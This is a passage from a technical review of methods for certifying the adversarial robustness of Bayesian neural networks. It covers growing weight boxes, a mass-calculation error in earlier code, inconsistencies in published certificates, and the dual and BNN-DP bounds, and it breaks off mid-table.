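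$$v_j^+ = \begin{cases}\lambda\sigma_j(1+\rho) & g_j \ge 0\\ \lambda\sigma_j & g_j < 0\end{cases} \qquad v_j^- = \begin{cases}\lambda\sigma_j(1+\rho) & g_j \le 0\\ \lambda\sigma_j & g_j > 0\end{cases}$$

The first box runs from $w_j - v_j^-$ to $w_j + v_j^+$ in each weight, and later boxes use multiples of these distances. GIE extends the box in both directions for weights whose derivative is zero. These are common in ReLU networks, because a weight that feeds an inactive neuron has no effect on the output until the neuron becomes active.

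At the draw $(0.5, 0.4)$, raising either weight increases the output and so reduces the margin. With a half-width of 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, GIE therefore extends the box from $[0, 1] \times [-0.1, 0.9]$ to $[-0.1, 1] \times [-0.2, 0.9]$. The largest output is still 0.99, but the mass rises from 0.121 to 0.151.

Batten and colleagues state a proposition that both algorithms give bounds at least as high as fixed boxes do, provided all three use the same draws and the same λ. For PIE, this holds because the algorithm first tests the fixed box for each draw, and if that box passes, the box PIE finally keeps contains it. PIE therefore covers everything the fixed boxes cover.

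They write that the proof for GIE is similar, but it isn't, because GIE's first box is already larger than the fixed one. For example, in the two-weight network with $x = 1$, the draw $(-0.4, 1.2)$ with λ = 0.85 gives a fixed box whose largest output is $0.45 \times 2.05 = 0.92$, so the box is safe. Both derivatives are zero at this draw, so with ρ = 0.2 GIE starts with a half-width of 1.02. The largest output is then $0.62 \times 2.22 = 1.38$, and GIE discards the draw. Testing the fixed box first would repair the proposition and would require one extra propagation per draw.

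Both algorithms still centre their boxes on random draws. Any box is allowed as long as the proof succeeds, including one centred on the posterior mean. A box centred there holds as much mass as a randomly centred box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide holds on average.

### What the growing boxes achieve

The main comparison uses six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper on boxes and two new ones with broader posteriors. Batten and colleagues gave each method the same number of LBP calls per image and tuned the half-width of the fixed boxes by grid search. The last three columns give the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ over the test images, in per cent. A name such as 2x256 means two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

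| Network | Weights | Accuracy (%) | ε | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 101,770 | 96 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1x256 | 203,530 | 94 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 1x512 | 407,050 | 94 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2x256 | 269,322 | 92 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2x512 | 669,706 | 82 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2x1024 | 1,863,690 | 68 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
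| 2x50, broader posterior | 42,310 | 96 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2x150, broader posterior | 141,910 | 92 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |

Growing boxes help most in the networks with one hidden layer, where the bounds at least double. They add little for the two-layer networks from 2020, and no method proves anything for the largest network. Mass alone can't explain that failure, because with 1.86 million weights, a box centred at the mean needs λ ≈ 5.4 to hold 0.9 of the mass, not much more than the 4.9 for the smallest of the six networks. The propagation gets worse because more weights vary at once and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Batten and colleagues suggest replacing bound propagation with tighter verification.

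An average bound of 50% is closer to the share of images for which the proof works than to the share of the posterior that is safe for a typical image. For 1x256, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% without the gradient. Such extreme values are expected because, by the formula for the mass, a box centred at the mean with 101,770 weights has almost no mass at λ = 4 but a mass of 0.94 at λ = 5. This jump probably also explains why PIE needed eight expansions to get a meaningful bound and no more than 13 to reach its best one.

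The gradient contributes little on most MNIST networks. The accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the table uses 50 images, as the tests of ρ did. GIE's lead of 1.2 points over PIE on 1x256 would then amount to less than one image. The gradient can make a large difference on individual inputs. For one CIFAR-10 image, ρ = 0.2 raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Computing the gradients adds only 0.2% to 3.3% to the running time.

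In the published abstract, Batten and colleagues describe their bounds as up to 40% tighter, but no difference of that size appears in the table. The largest absolute gain is 32.4 percentage points (1x128), and the largest relative gain is a factor of 3.7 (1x512).

They also compared the bounds with estimates from 50 sampled networks per model, each checked by IBP, and found a gap for most networks. Since IBP fails to certify some safe networks, the true gap may be wider. Their figures for accuracy under attack don't measure this gap, because the attacks used ε = 0.05, which is between two and 50 times the certified perturbation.

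The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are 22.0% for fixed boxes, 27.1% for PIE and 35.6% for GIE. But the table gives ε = 0 for this row in the version that carries the conference's proceedings notice. If that value is correct, the adversary can't change the image, so the row contains no result about adversarial robustness. It does isolate the effect of uncertain weights. The network classifies 72% of the images correctly and only its last three layers are Bayesian, yet the best method proves an average of just 35.6% without any perturbation.

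### The error in the 2020 code

While rerunning the earlier method, Batten and colleagues found that its code miscalculated the total mass of several boxes. For each weight, the code combined the intervals from all the boxes and computed their probability, then multiplied these probabilities across weights. It should have multiplied across weights within each box and then added the boxes' masses.

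The safe boxes $A = [0,2] \times [0,0.5]$ and $B = [0,0.5] \times [0,2]$ from the previous section show the effect. Their union has a mass of 0.146. The code would merge the intervals for each weight into $[0,2]$ and return $0.477^2 = 0.228$, the mass of the whole square $[0,2] \times [0,2]$, which is not safe. In general, $N$ boxes in $n$ weights can combine into as many as $N^n$ boxes, of which the verifier has checked only $N$.

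The overestimate grows with the number of draws. With 2,000 draws, the merged interval for a weight typically extends 3.4 standard deviations to either side even without the margin, so nearly every factor is close to 1. The product then approaches 1 even if the boxes cover almost nothing.

Batten and colleagues print the relevant code and report that two machine-learning researchers independently found the same error without being told to expect one. They attribute the error to the implementation and consider the method correct. The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues may have contributed to the confusion, since the dimension-by-dimension merging it describes is close to what the code does.

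The published values from 2020 should therefore not be used. Wicker and colleagues reported non-trivial bounds for networks with more than a million weights. Of the six MNIST networks, only 2x1024 is that large, and its corrected bound is 0.0%. For 2x512, they reported a bound within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks, but the corrected bound is 22.0%. For 2x256, they certified more than 0.9 for over half of 100 images, which is compatible with the corrected average of 72.0%.

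The 2020 paper also reports lower bounds between 0.9701 and 0.9999 for four properties of a vertical collision avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons, using 2,000 to 10,500 draws for each. Batten and colleagues did not recompute these bounds. The network has 7,177 weights. Even if 10,500 boxes could all be centred at the mean without overlapping, they would need a half-width of 3.2 standard deviations to contain 0.97 of the posterior probability, and with random centres they would have to be much wider. The bounds could be true, but the calculation behind them is faulty and doesn't support them.

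### Certified collision avoidance with five boxes

The largest study in the 2023 preprint concerns horizontal collision avoidance. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 BNNs to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They divided the input space into about 1.8 million regions and computed lower and upper bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each. A region counted as safe if the lower bound exceeded 0.98 and as unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05.

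| Correct advisory | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak turns | 79.3% and 79.7% | 10.5% and 11.3% | 10.0% and 8.8% |
| Strong turns | 53.4% and 55.0% | 34.0% and 37.0% | 12.5% and 7.9% |
| All | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% |

They conclude that the system's 92% accuracy hides many decisions that are correct but not robust, and suggest that strong turns do worst because they have the least training data. The whole computation took 61 hours. (The counts contain a small slip: the three outcomes for strong left add up to 189,763 regions, but the stated total is 178,853.)

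For all these properties they used LBP with five boxes and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. At λ = 2.5, $p_\lambda$ is 0.98758. The preprint puts the number of weights at about 5,000, so the five boxes together hold at most

$$5 \times 0.98758^{5000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-27}.$$

The lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ can't be larger than this, but the table requires more than 0.98.

The figure of 5,000 may be too high. The preprint lists four input widths, and a network with four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases. This raises the limit to $8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is still more than a million times too small. Five boxes with this margin could hold a probability of 0.98 only in a network with at most 130 weights, and only if all five could be centred on the mean without overlapping.

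The regions certified as unsafe have the same problem. An upper bound below 0.05 requires unsafe boxes with a mass above 0.95. With 1,255 weights, the upper bound can't fall below 0.999999. Under the published formula and settings, all 1.8 million regions should be in the "neither" column.

### Could another reading explain the figures?

The limit applies only to Gaussian posteriors with independent weights. Wicker and colleagues also trained networks with HMC, which represents the posterior as a short list of weight vectors, so a few of them can hold a large share of the probability. But they report this table's running time in their discussion of variational inference, and they describe the variational posterior as a Gaussian with diagonal covariance.

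The variance-based half-width in the pseudocode makes the box narrower and the discrepancy larger for any weight with a standard deviation below 1. Most posterior standard deviations are probably below 1, since the prior variance was 0.5.

Elsewhere they define a box as $[w - \gamma, w + \gamma]$. If γ = 2.5 were an absolute distance, a box could contain nearly all of a narrow posterior. It would also contain networks in which the true class's output bias is 2.5 lower and a rival's is 2.5 higher, and every output weight could vary by the same amount. The true class would need a lead of more than 5 points just to offset the bias shifts. It seems implausible that three quarters of the regions would pass.

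The correction for overlapping boxes in the preprint's appendix does not resolve the discrepancy either. A correct treatment of overlaps can give at most the sum of the boxes' masses, which the calculation above already allows.

The error in the 2020 code does not explain the numbers by itself. Five random intervals of ±2.5 standard deviations, merged into one, cover on average 99.81% of a weight's probability. Multiplying this over 1,255 weights gives about 0.09, even if all five boxes pass. The 2023 preprint also links to a different repository from the one Batten and colleagues examined, so their finding is not evidence about the preprint's code.

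The reported settings contradict the reported results. The margins may have been wider than stated, since with 1,255 weights a single box centred at the mean needs a half-width of 4.3 standard deviations to hold 0.98 of the posterior mass. Alternatively, there may have been many more boxes, or the mass calculation may have been wrong. The arithmetic doesn't show which explanation is right, or that the BNNs are less robust than the table suggests. But a reader can't derive the 74% as a certificate from the published method, so it should not be cited as one.

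### Concrete, power plants and MNIST

The same check applies to the other variational results in the preprint. The first two rows below are for collision avoidance, one for each count of weights. The concrete data have eight inputs, and the power plant data normally have four.

| Reported lower bound | Weights | Boxes | Half-width λ | Largest possible mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98 | 5,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |
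| Collision avoidance, $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98 | 1,255 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Concrete strength, $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.7 | 1,001 | 10 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Power plant output, $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.7 | 601 | 10 | 2 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| MNIST, averaged probability above 0.5 | 101,770 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵² |

For the two regression tasks, the robust radius requires safe boxes with a mass above 0.7, and the unrobust radius requires unsafe boxes with a mass above 0.3. The boxes cannot reach either mass with these settings. The search for the robust radius starts at ε = 0 and would stop there, because the proof fails even on the unchanged input. The radii of 0.03 and 0.06 for concrete, and 0.18 and 0.32 for power plants, therefore lack support.

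For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues bounded the averaged prediction on 1,000 test images. They report that the average lower bound for the true class stays above one half up to ε = 0.075, and that the bounds remain informative on average at ε = 0.25. They also ran the network on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, which belong to none of the network's classes, and report that no adversary could push any digit's probability above 0.4 for ε up to 0.06.

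If the boxes hold almost no posterior mass, the formula for the averaged prediction must give bounds of almost 0 and 1, whatever the network predicts for weights inside the boxes. The reported values could come from averaging over only those weights, but that average would not be a bound, and the pseudocode includes the term for the weights outside the boxes. The same doubt applies to the variational results on decision robustness in collision avoidance, which report an average gap of 0.08 between the bounds where the formula requires nearly 1. It also applies to the traffic-sign certificates discussed below, which use three boxes of 3 standard deviations for a network with 471,000 weights.

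Wicker and colleagues also computed robust and unrobust radii for MNIST networks of different sizes. The gap between them widened with more layers and more neurons, mainly because the unrobust radius grew. One would expect this from looser bound propagation, but no radius could have been certified for any of these networks with five boxes of this width.

As a sanity check, they ran 100 attacks of 25 gradient steps each on one BNN, and every result fell between their bounds. A result outside the bounds would have proved an error, but passing this test is only weak evidence that the bounds are correct, because bounds computed from an incorrect mass would also pass if the network was fairly robust.

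### The 2024 version

In the conference version, Wicker and colleagues left out the table of 1.8 million regions and both regression tasks. They tested horizontal collision avoidance again, with 1,000 test inputs, and this time varied the number of boxes and the margin. More boxes and wider margins both raised the bounds. With a wide enough margin, a single box gave an average lower bound of 0.8 on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for a network trained to be certifiable.

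This figure passes the check. With 1,255 weights, a box centred on the posterior mean can contain 0.8 of the posterior probability if its half-width is at least 3.75 standard deviations. A box centred on a random posterior draw needs a half-width of about 5.3 standard deviations to contain that much on average. These boxes are 1.5 to 2 times as wide as those in the preprint, so the preprint's margin of 2.5 standard deviations could not have produced the 0.8 figure.

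The new MNIST results are harder to interpret. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and ordinary training, Wicker and colleagues report certifying only low values of $P_{\text{safe}}$, even at ε = 0.001. In the next experiment, with the same training and ε, they report bounds above 0.7 for all networks with one hidden layer, regardless of width. Different margins might explain the discrepancy. A bound of 0.7 is possible for the 100-neuron network, which has 79,510 weights, if a box centered at the mean extends 4.6 standard deviations in each direction.

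The 2024 paper cites Batten and colleagues but misclassifies their LBP method as mixed-integer programming and does not mention the error they found. Future papers could easily prevent such doubts by reporting the total mass of the boxes next to each bound. The algorithm already computes this number, and readers could see from it how much of the posterior a certificate covers.

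## How can the averaged prediction be bounded without boxes?

The box bound on the averaged prediction assumes the worst network in each weight box and the worst possible output outside the boxes. Two other methods instead average over the weights as they work through the network. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) does this with duality, a tool from optimisation, and BNN-DP (Adams and colleagues) uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by working backwards from the last.

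A single neuron shows how much there is to gain. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, where $w$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the adversary picks $x$ from $[0.9, 1.1]$. If a normal variable has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after a ReLU is

$$g(\mu,\sigma) = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Here $wx$ has mean $x$ and standard deviation $0.5x$, so

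$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)] = x\,\big(\Phi(2) + 0.5\,\varphi(2)\big) = 1.004\,x.$$

The average therefore lies in $[0.904, 1.105]$.

A weight box that extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean lets $w$ range from −0.5 to 2.5. The product $wx$ then ranges from −0.55 to 2.75, so the box only bounds the average to $[0, 2.75]$. Splitting the box into six, each a standard deviation wide, narrows this to $[0.68, 1.38]$. (The upper limit includes the 0.004 that weights above 2.5 can contribute.) But splitting every weight's range into six takes $6^n$ boxes for $n$ weights.

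### The property as an inequality between averages

Berrada and colleagues verify statements of the form "for every allowed distribution of inputs, some function of the output distribution is at most zero". Allowing a distribution of inputs lets them cover sensor noise as well as adversaries. For an adversary who picks one point of $T$, each allowed distribution puts all its probability on a single point. Decision robustness then requires, for each rival $j$ of the true class $c$,

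$$\max_{x\in T}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\sigma_j(f^w(x)) - \sigma_c(f^w(x))\big] \le 0.$$

The paper prints the two classes the wrong way round.

This test compares the two classes at the same input, so it can succeed where separate bounds for each class fail. The earlier example, with averaged probabilities of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) at one input and (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) at another, failed with separate bounds but passes this test because the first class leads the second by 0.15 at one input and 0.02 at the other. Unlike with $P_{\text{safe}}$, combining the proofs for nine rival classes does not weaken the guarantee, because each proof concerns the same average and either holds or doesn't.

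### Replacing multipliers with functions

An ordinary network is a chain of equations, each linking the values in one layer to those in the next. Verification by Lagrangian duality replaces these equations with penalties for breaking them. Each penalty is the violation times a fixed weight, called a multiplier. One can then optimise each layer separately, and the result is a valid bound whatever the multipliers are.

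In a BNN, the values in one layer determine only a distribution over the values in the next. A linear penalty, with a fixed multiplier for each value, can depend only on the mean of that distribution. Berrada and colleagues therefore let the penalty be any function $\lambda_k$ of the values in layer $k$, and call the method a functional Lagrangian.

The proof that this gives a bound takes a few lines. Let $x_0$ be the input, $x_1, \dots, x_{K-1}$ the values that successive layers compute before their ReLUs, and $x_K$ the final scores. Write $c(x_K)$ for the difference between the rival's softmax probability and the true class's. For any functions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$,

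$$c(x_K) = \big[c(x_K) - \lambda_K(x_K)\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) - \lambda_k(x_k)\big] + \lambda_1(x_1),$$

because each $\lambda$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Now average over the weights. Weights in different layers are independent, so once $x_k$ is known, the earlier layers have no further influence on $x_{k+1}$. No average exceeds the largest value of the thing averaged, so if $\mathcal{X}_k$ contains every value that $x_k$ can take,

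$$\mathbb{E}[c(x_K)] \le \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}_K}\big[c(x)-\lambda_K(x)\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}_k}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\mid x_k=x\big]-\lambda_k(x)\Big) + \max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_1(x_1)\mid x_0=x\big].$$

This bound holds by weak duality, so if the right-hand side is at most zero, the rival can't win anywhere in $T$. It holds for any choice of functions, though a bad choice makes it loose. One can therefore search for good functions by gradient descent and compute the maxima rigorously only at the end. For the MNIST experiments below, Berrada and colleagues took 3,000 gradient steps and used an attack to estimate the hardest maximum until the final evaluation.

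The bound is exact if one sets $\lambda_K = c$ and then works backwards:

$$\lambda_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\mid x_k = x\big].$$

All terms but the last are then zero, and the last is the true worst-case average. But $\lambda_1$ is now the averaged output of the rest of the network, which we already could not compute.

### Which functions are tractable

With linear functions, $\lambda_k(x) = \theta_k^\top x$, the averages are easy:

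$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta^\top(W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+b)\big] = \theta^\top\big(\mathbb{E}[W]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathbb{E}[b]\big).$$

Only the mean weights appear, and the maximum over a hidden layer splits into one small problem per neuron. For a network with fixed weights, this is the same as a standard dual method based on linear programming. The spread of the weights matters only because it enlarges the sets $\mathcal{X}_k$.

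Quadratic functions also use the variances of the weights, and exponential functions use more of the distribution through its moment generating function. Both have closed-form averages for Gaussian weights and for dropout, but they make the maxima harder to find. Berrada and colleagues use linear functions in all their BNN experiments.

The last layer needs separate treatment because of the softmax. It can be solved exactly by trying every combination in which each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. For ten classes there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations, which a cluster of CPUs can check in milliseconds. For 100 classes there would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$, so a user would have to use a looser bound on the softmax.

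### Why the posterior has to be truncated

For the neuron from the beginning of this section, take $c$ to be the ReLU itself and $\lambda(x_1) = \theta x_1$ with θ ≥ 0. The mean of $w$ is 1, so the upper bound is

$$\max_{x_1\in\mathcal{X}_1}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\theta x_1\big] + 1.1\,\theta.$$

If $w$ stays within three standard deviations of its mean, $\mathcal{X}_1$ is $[-0.55, 2.75]$. The best choice, θ = 0.83, gives an upper bound of 1.375, and the matching lower bound is 0.9. The dual's range of $[0.9, 1.375]$ is much narrower than the $[0, 2.75]$ that a single box gives for the same weights, but wider than the exact range of $[0.904, 1.105]$.

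If $w$ can vary by five standard deviations, the upper bound rises to 1.925. It keeps growing in proportion to the range, because no straight line stays close to a ReLU on both sides of zero. The bound is infinite for a full Gaussian, so Berrada and colleagues cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations.

A posterior truncated in this way is the original restricted to a single weight box around its mean, and that box can again hold very little of the original's probability mass. For the MNIST network with 101,770 weights, the box holds about $3 \times 10^{-120}$ of the Gaussian posterior. Adams and colleagues argue that the dual bounds therefore aren't guarantees for the BNN. In their example, a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, truncation at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior.

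The objection is correct, but there are two ways around it. The simpler one is to deploy the truncated posterior, since the guarantee applies to it in full. Its predictions are probably almost the same as the untruncated posterior's, because truncation reduces each weight's standard deviation by only 1.3%, but this doesn't prove that they are.

The other is to truncate further out. If the box has mass $m$ and the true class's average lead within it is at least $d$, then its lead over the whole posterior is at least

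$$m\,d - (1-m).$$

For the same MNIST network, $m$ is 0.94 at five standard deviations, so a lead of 0.07 is enough. At three standard deviations, no lead is large enough.

Truncation also causes an error in the paper's worked example, which bounds the average of $e^{-X}$ for a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1, truncated to the interval $[0, 1]$. The calculation uses the mean before truncation, 1, and gets an upper bound of 0.37, which is below the true average of 0.607. The mean after truncation is 0.54, which gives a correct upper bound of 0.659. The BNN experiments don't have this problem because they truncate Gaussians symmetrically, which leaves the mean unchanged.

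### What the dual method certified

Berrada and colleagues used the first 500 test images and the six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper on boxes, with weights truncated at three standard deviations. These networks were not trained to be easy to verify. The baseline is LBP over all the weights that remain after truncation, without averaging. The last three columns give percentages of images.

| Network | ε | Certified by LBP | Certified by the dual | Correct under attack |
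|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x128 | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| 1x256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| 1x512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 | 82.8 |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 |
| 2x512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| 2x1024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 74.8 |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns. These differ by less than two percentage points for 2x512 and by more than 32 for 2x1024. The dual took roughly 520 seconds, in addition to about 17 seconds for LBP.

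The result depends heavily on the sets $\mathcal{X}_k$, which come from bound propagation. Computing them with IBP instead of LBP lowered the certified share for 1x128 from 77.2% to 65.2%. This fits the algebra, because with linear functions the spread of the weights affects the result only through these sets.

The row for 2x1024 also shows how much depends on the truncation. For 39.4% of the images, LBP in effect proves that every network within three standard deviations of the mean is robust. But Batten and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.0% on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the same network and ε. The two results are consistent because a box of this width holds only about $10^{-2188}$ of the Gaussian posterior's probability mass.

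Berrada and colleagues also certify how well a BNN detects unfamiliar images when an adversary can alter them. They measure this by the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. For a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on digits and tested against letters, the dual raised the guaranteed AUC from 55.4% to 65.0% at ε = 0.01. For their largest convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, it rose from 0% to 29.5% at ε = 0.001. The abstract highlights the second result, but 29.5% is below the 50% that a detector would get under any attack by giving every image the same score. The large network is also only slightly Bayesian, because dropout affects a single layer of 128 neurons.

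An experiment on an ordinary network with random input noise suggests that better functions could help a lot. Linear functions gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.6%, and adding an exponential term at the input layer raised this to 23.2%.

### BNN-DP: computing the average backwards

Adams and colleagues treat the network as a random process. The state after layer $k$ is the vector $z_k$ of neuron values after the ReLU, and each layer's weights are a fresh random influence that produces the next state. If $h$ is the softmax (for classification) or the identity (for regression), one defines

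$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W_K z + b_K)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1} z + b_{k-1})\big)\big].$$

$V_k(z)$ is the average final output given that layer $k$ has produced $z$. By the law of total expectation, $V_0(x)$ is the averaged prediction at input $x$. These functions make the dual exact, apart from whether values are taken before or after the ReLU. BNN-DP bounds them above and below by piecewise linear functions, and an upper bound of this kind would be a valid choice of $\lambda_k$ in the dual. Truncation therefore results from using plain linear functions, not from duality itself.

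Averaging one layer at a time is easier than averaging over all the weights because of what happens when one fixes $z$. The input to neuron $i$ of the next layer is then a weighted sum of normal variables with known factors, so it is itself normal, with mean and variance

$$m_i(z) = \mu_i^\top \begin{pmatrix} z\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_i(z) = \begin{pmatrix} z\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \Sigma_i \begin{pmatrix} z\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

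Here $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of the neuron's incoming weights and bias. Weights of the same neuron may be correlated, but weights of different neurons or layers must be independent, because otherwise the method would have to split up weight space as well.

Hundreds of random weights thus become one random number per neuron. Suppose 100 fully bright pixels feed a neuron through independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 because independent errors mostly cancel, so a shift of three standard deviations is 0.3. In a weight box of three standard deviations, all 100 weights can be at their upper ends together, which shifts the sum by 3.

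### Piecewise linear bounds

If $V_k$ is linear, with coefficients $a_i$ and constant β, the step backwards has a formula:

$$V_{k-1}(z) = \sum_i a_i\, g\big(m_i(z), \sqrt{s_i(z)}\big) + \beta.$$

This function is no longer linear in $z$, so BNN-DP must enclose it between linear functions before the next step. Adams and colleagues prove that each $g(m_i(z), \sqrt{s_i(z)})$ is convex in $z$, which means its graph lies above its tangents and below its chords.

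With a fixed bias of −1, the neuron from the start of this section has an average output of 0.134 at $x = 0.9$, 0.199 at $x = 1$ and 0.273 at $x = 1.1$. The average curves slightly upward, so the tangent at $x = 1$ is a lower bound, with values from 0.130 to 0.269, and the chord between the two ends is an upper bound. The two bounds are never more than 0.005 apart on this interval. A weight box of three standard deviations would allow any output from 0 to 1.75.

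In regression, the last layer is already linear, so a network with one hidden layer needs this step only once. The lower bound is the tangent. For the upper bound, a chord would have to account for every corner of the region, and a box in 784 dimensions has $2^{784}$ corners. BNN-DP instead bounds the standard deviation $\sqrt{s_i(z)}$ by a linear function and then places a plane above $g$. Both steps add error.

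In deeper networks, Gaussian weights can produce arbitrarily large neuron values, so a linear function can't enclose a curved $V_k$ tightly over its whole domain. BNN-DP therefore divides the space of neuron values in each layer into a main region, which should hold nearly all the probability, and everything outside it, with separate linear bounds for each. To move back a layer, the method needs the probability of each region and each neuron's average contribution within it, and it again bounds both linearly in $z$. Splitting the main region further can tighten the bounds, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The rest of the computation takes polynomial time. In almost all the experiments, two regions per hidden layer were enough.

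The softmax adds another error, because BNN-DP replaces it within each region with its smallest or largest value there. If there is just one box of scores and the rest, the test that rival $j$ can't beat class $c$ is

$$e^{\zeta_j^U} - e^{\zeta_c^L} + \Big(\frac1P - 1\Big)\sum_l e^{\zeta_l^U} \le 0,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the scores lie in the box, and $\zeta^L$ and $\zeta^U$ are its lower and upper limits. In the earlier example, the true class's score was in $[2, 3]$ and the rivals' scores were in $[0, 1]$ and $[-1, 0.5]$. The true class passes if the scores lie in these ranges with a probability of at least 0.84. This box has one dimension per class, whereas a weight box has one per weight, so it is much easier to make it hold most of the probability.

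BNN-DP bounds $V_0$ above and below by linear functions of $x$, and only then searches $T$ for the worst $x$. This evaluates all networks at the same input, which avoids a weakness of the box bound, which picks a worst input separately for each box.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The recursion for $V_k$ is correct, but some of the formulas for regions are not. For a neuron whose input ζ is normal, the contribution from the region between $a$ and $b$, with $0 \le a < b$, should be

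$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta-a)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta-b)] + a\Pr(\zeta\ge a) - b\Pr(\zeta\ge b).$$

In the main text of the BNN-DP paper, the formula's first two terms are identical and cancel. The appendix restores them but prints $\zeta + a$ and $\zeta + b$. For an input with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 and the region from 0.5 to 1.5, the appendix formula gives −0.82 instead of the correct 0.68. With several neurons, the formula also needs a factor that the proof omits, the probability that the other neurons lie in the region.

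For regions with no upper end, the paper states that the contribution is at most $\frac12\max(m, 0) + \sqrt{s/(2\pi)}$. For the same neuron and the region above 0, this bound is 0.70, but the true value is 1.004. The bound is valid if the region starts above the mean, and removing the factor of one half makes it valid everywhere.

These errors are all easy to fix, and the corrected method gives a sound bound for the full Gaussian posterior. The paper doesn't show whether the code has the same errors. Regression with one hidden layer needs none of these formulas, so those results are the safest to rely on. The other results are certificates only if the code uses the correct formulas.

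### Results for regression

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the dual on noisy samples from a two-dimensional sine function and on Kin8nm, a dataset of robot arm movements. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the mean output, averaged over 100 test inputs. The dual's posterior is truncated at three standard deviations.

| Network | ε | Sine: BNN-DP | Sine: dual | Robot arm: BNN-DP | Robot arm: dual |
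|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 1x512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 2.5 | 0.041 | 6.0 |
| 2x64 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 101.1 | 0.070 | 10.8 |
| 2x256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 92.1 | 0.968 | 2,715.9 |
| 3x64 | 0.0005 | 0.477 | 74.8 | 0.348 | 59,304.6 |
| 3x256 | 0.0005 | 14.180 | 2,882.3 | 69.488 | 21,877,545.4 |

With one hidden layer, BNN-DP's gap is about 0.04 regardless of width, as expected if the single relaxation step is nearly exact. The dual's gap tends to grow with width. Both methods took 7 to 14 seconds on average.

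With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, BNN-DP's bounds are far tighter than the dual's but still too loose to be useful. Its upper and lower bounds are 14 apart, while a sine wave of amplitude 1 varies by only 2. The gap is this large even though the perturbation is 20 times smaller than in the first two rows.

Some of the dual's gaps for the deepest networks are probably large because the search for good functions failed. A narrower truncation shrinks the sets $\mathcal{X}_k$, which can only lower the maxima in the bound, so the gap at three standard deviations shouldn't exceed the gap at five. But for the 3x256 network on the robot arm, the gap is 21.9 million at three and 3.4 million at five. BNN-DP's advantage there is partly due to the dual being badly tuned.

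### Results for classification

For classification, the measure is the largest ε at which the method can prove that the decision doesn't change, averaged over 100 test images. Larger values are better. "SD" is the number of standard deviations at which the dual truncates the posterior.

| Network | MNIST: BNN-DP | Dual, 5 SD | Dual, 3 SD | Fashion-MNIST: BNN-DP | Dual, 5 SD | Dual, 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
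| 1x64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 | 0.0080 |
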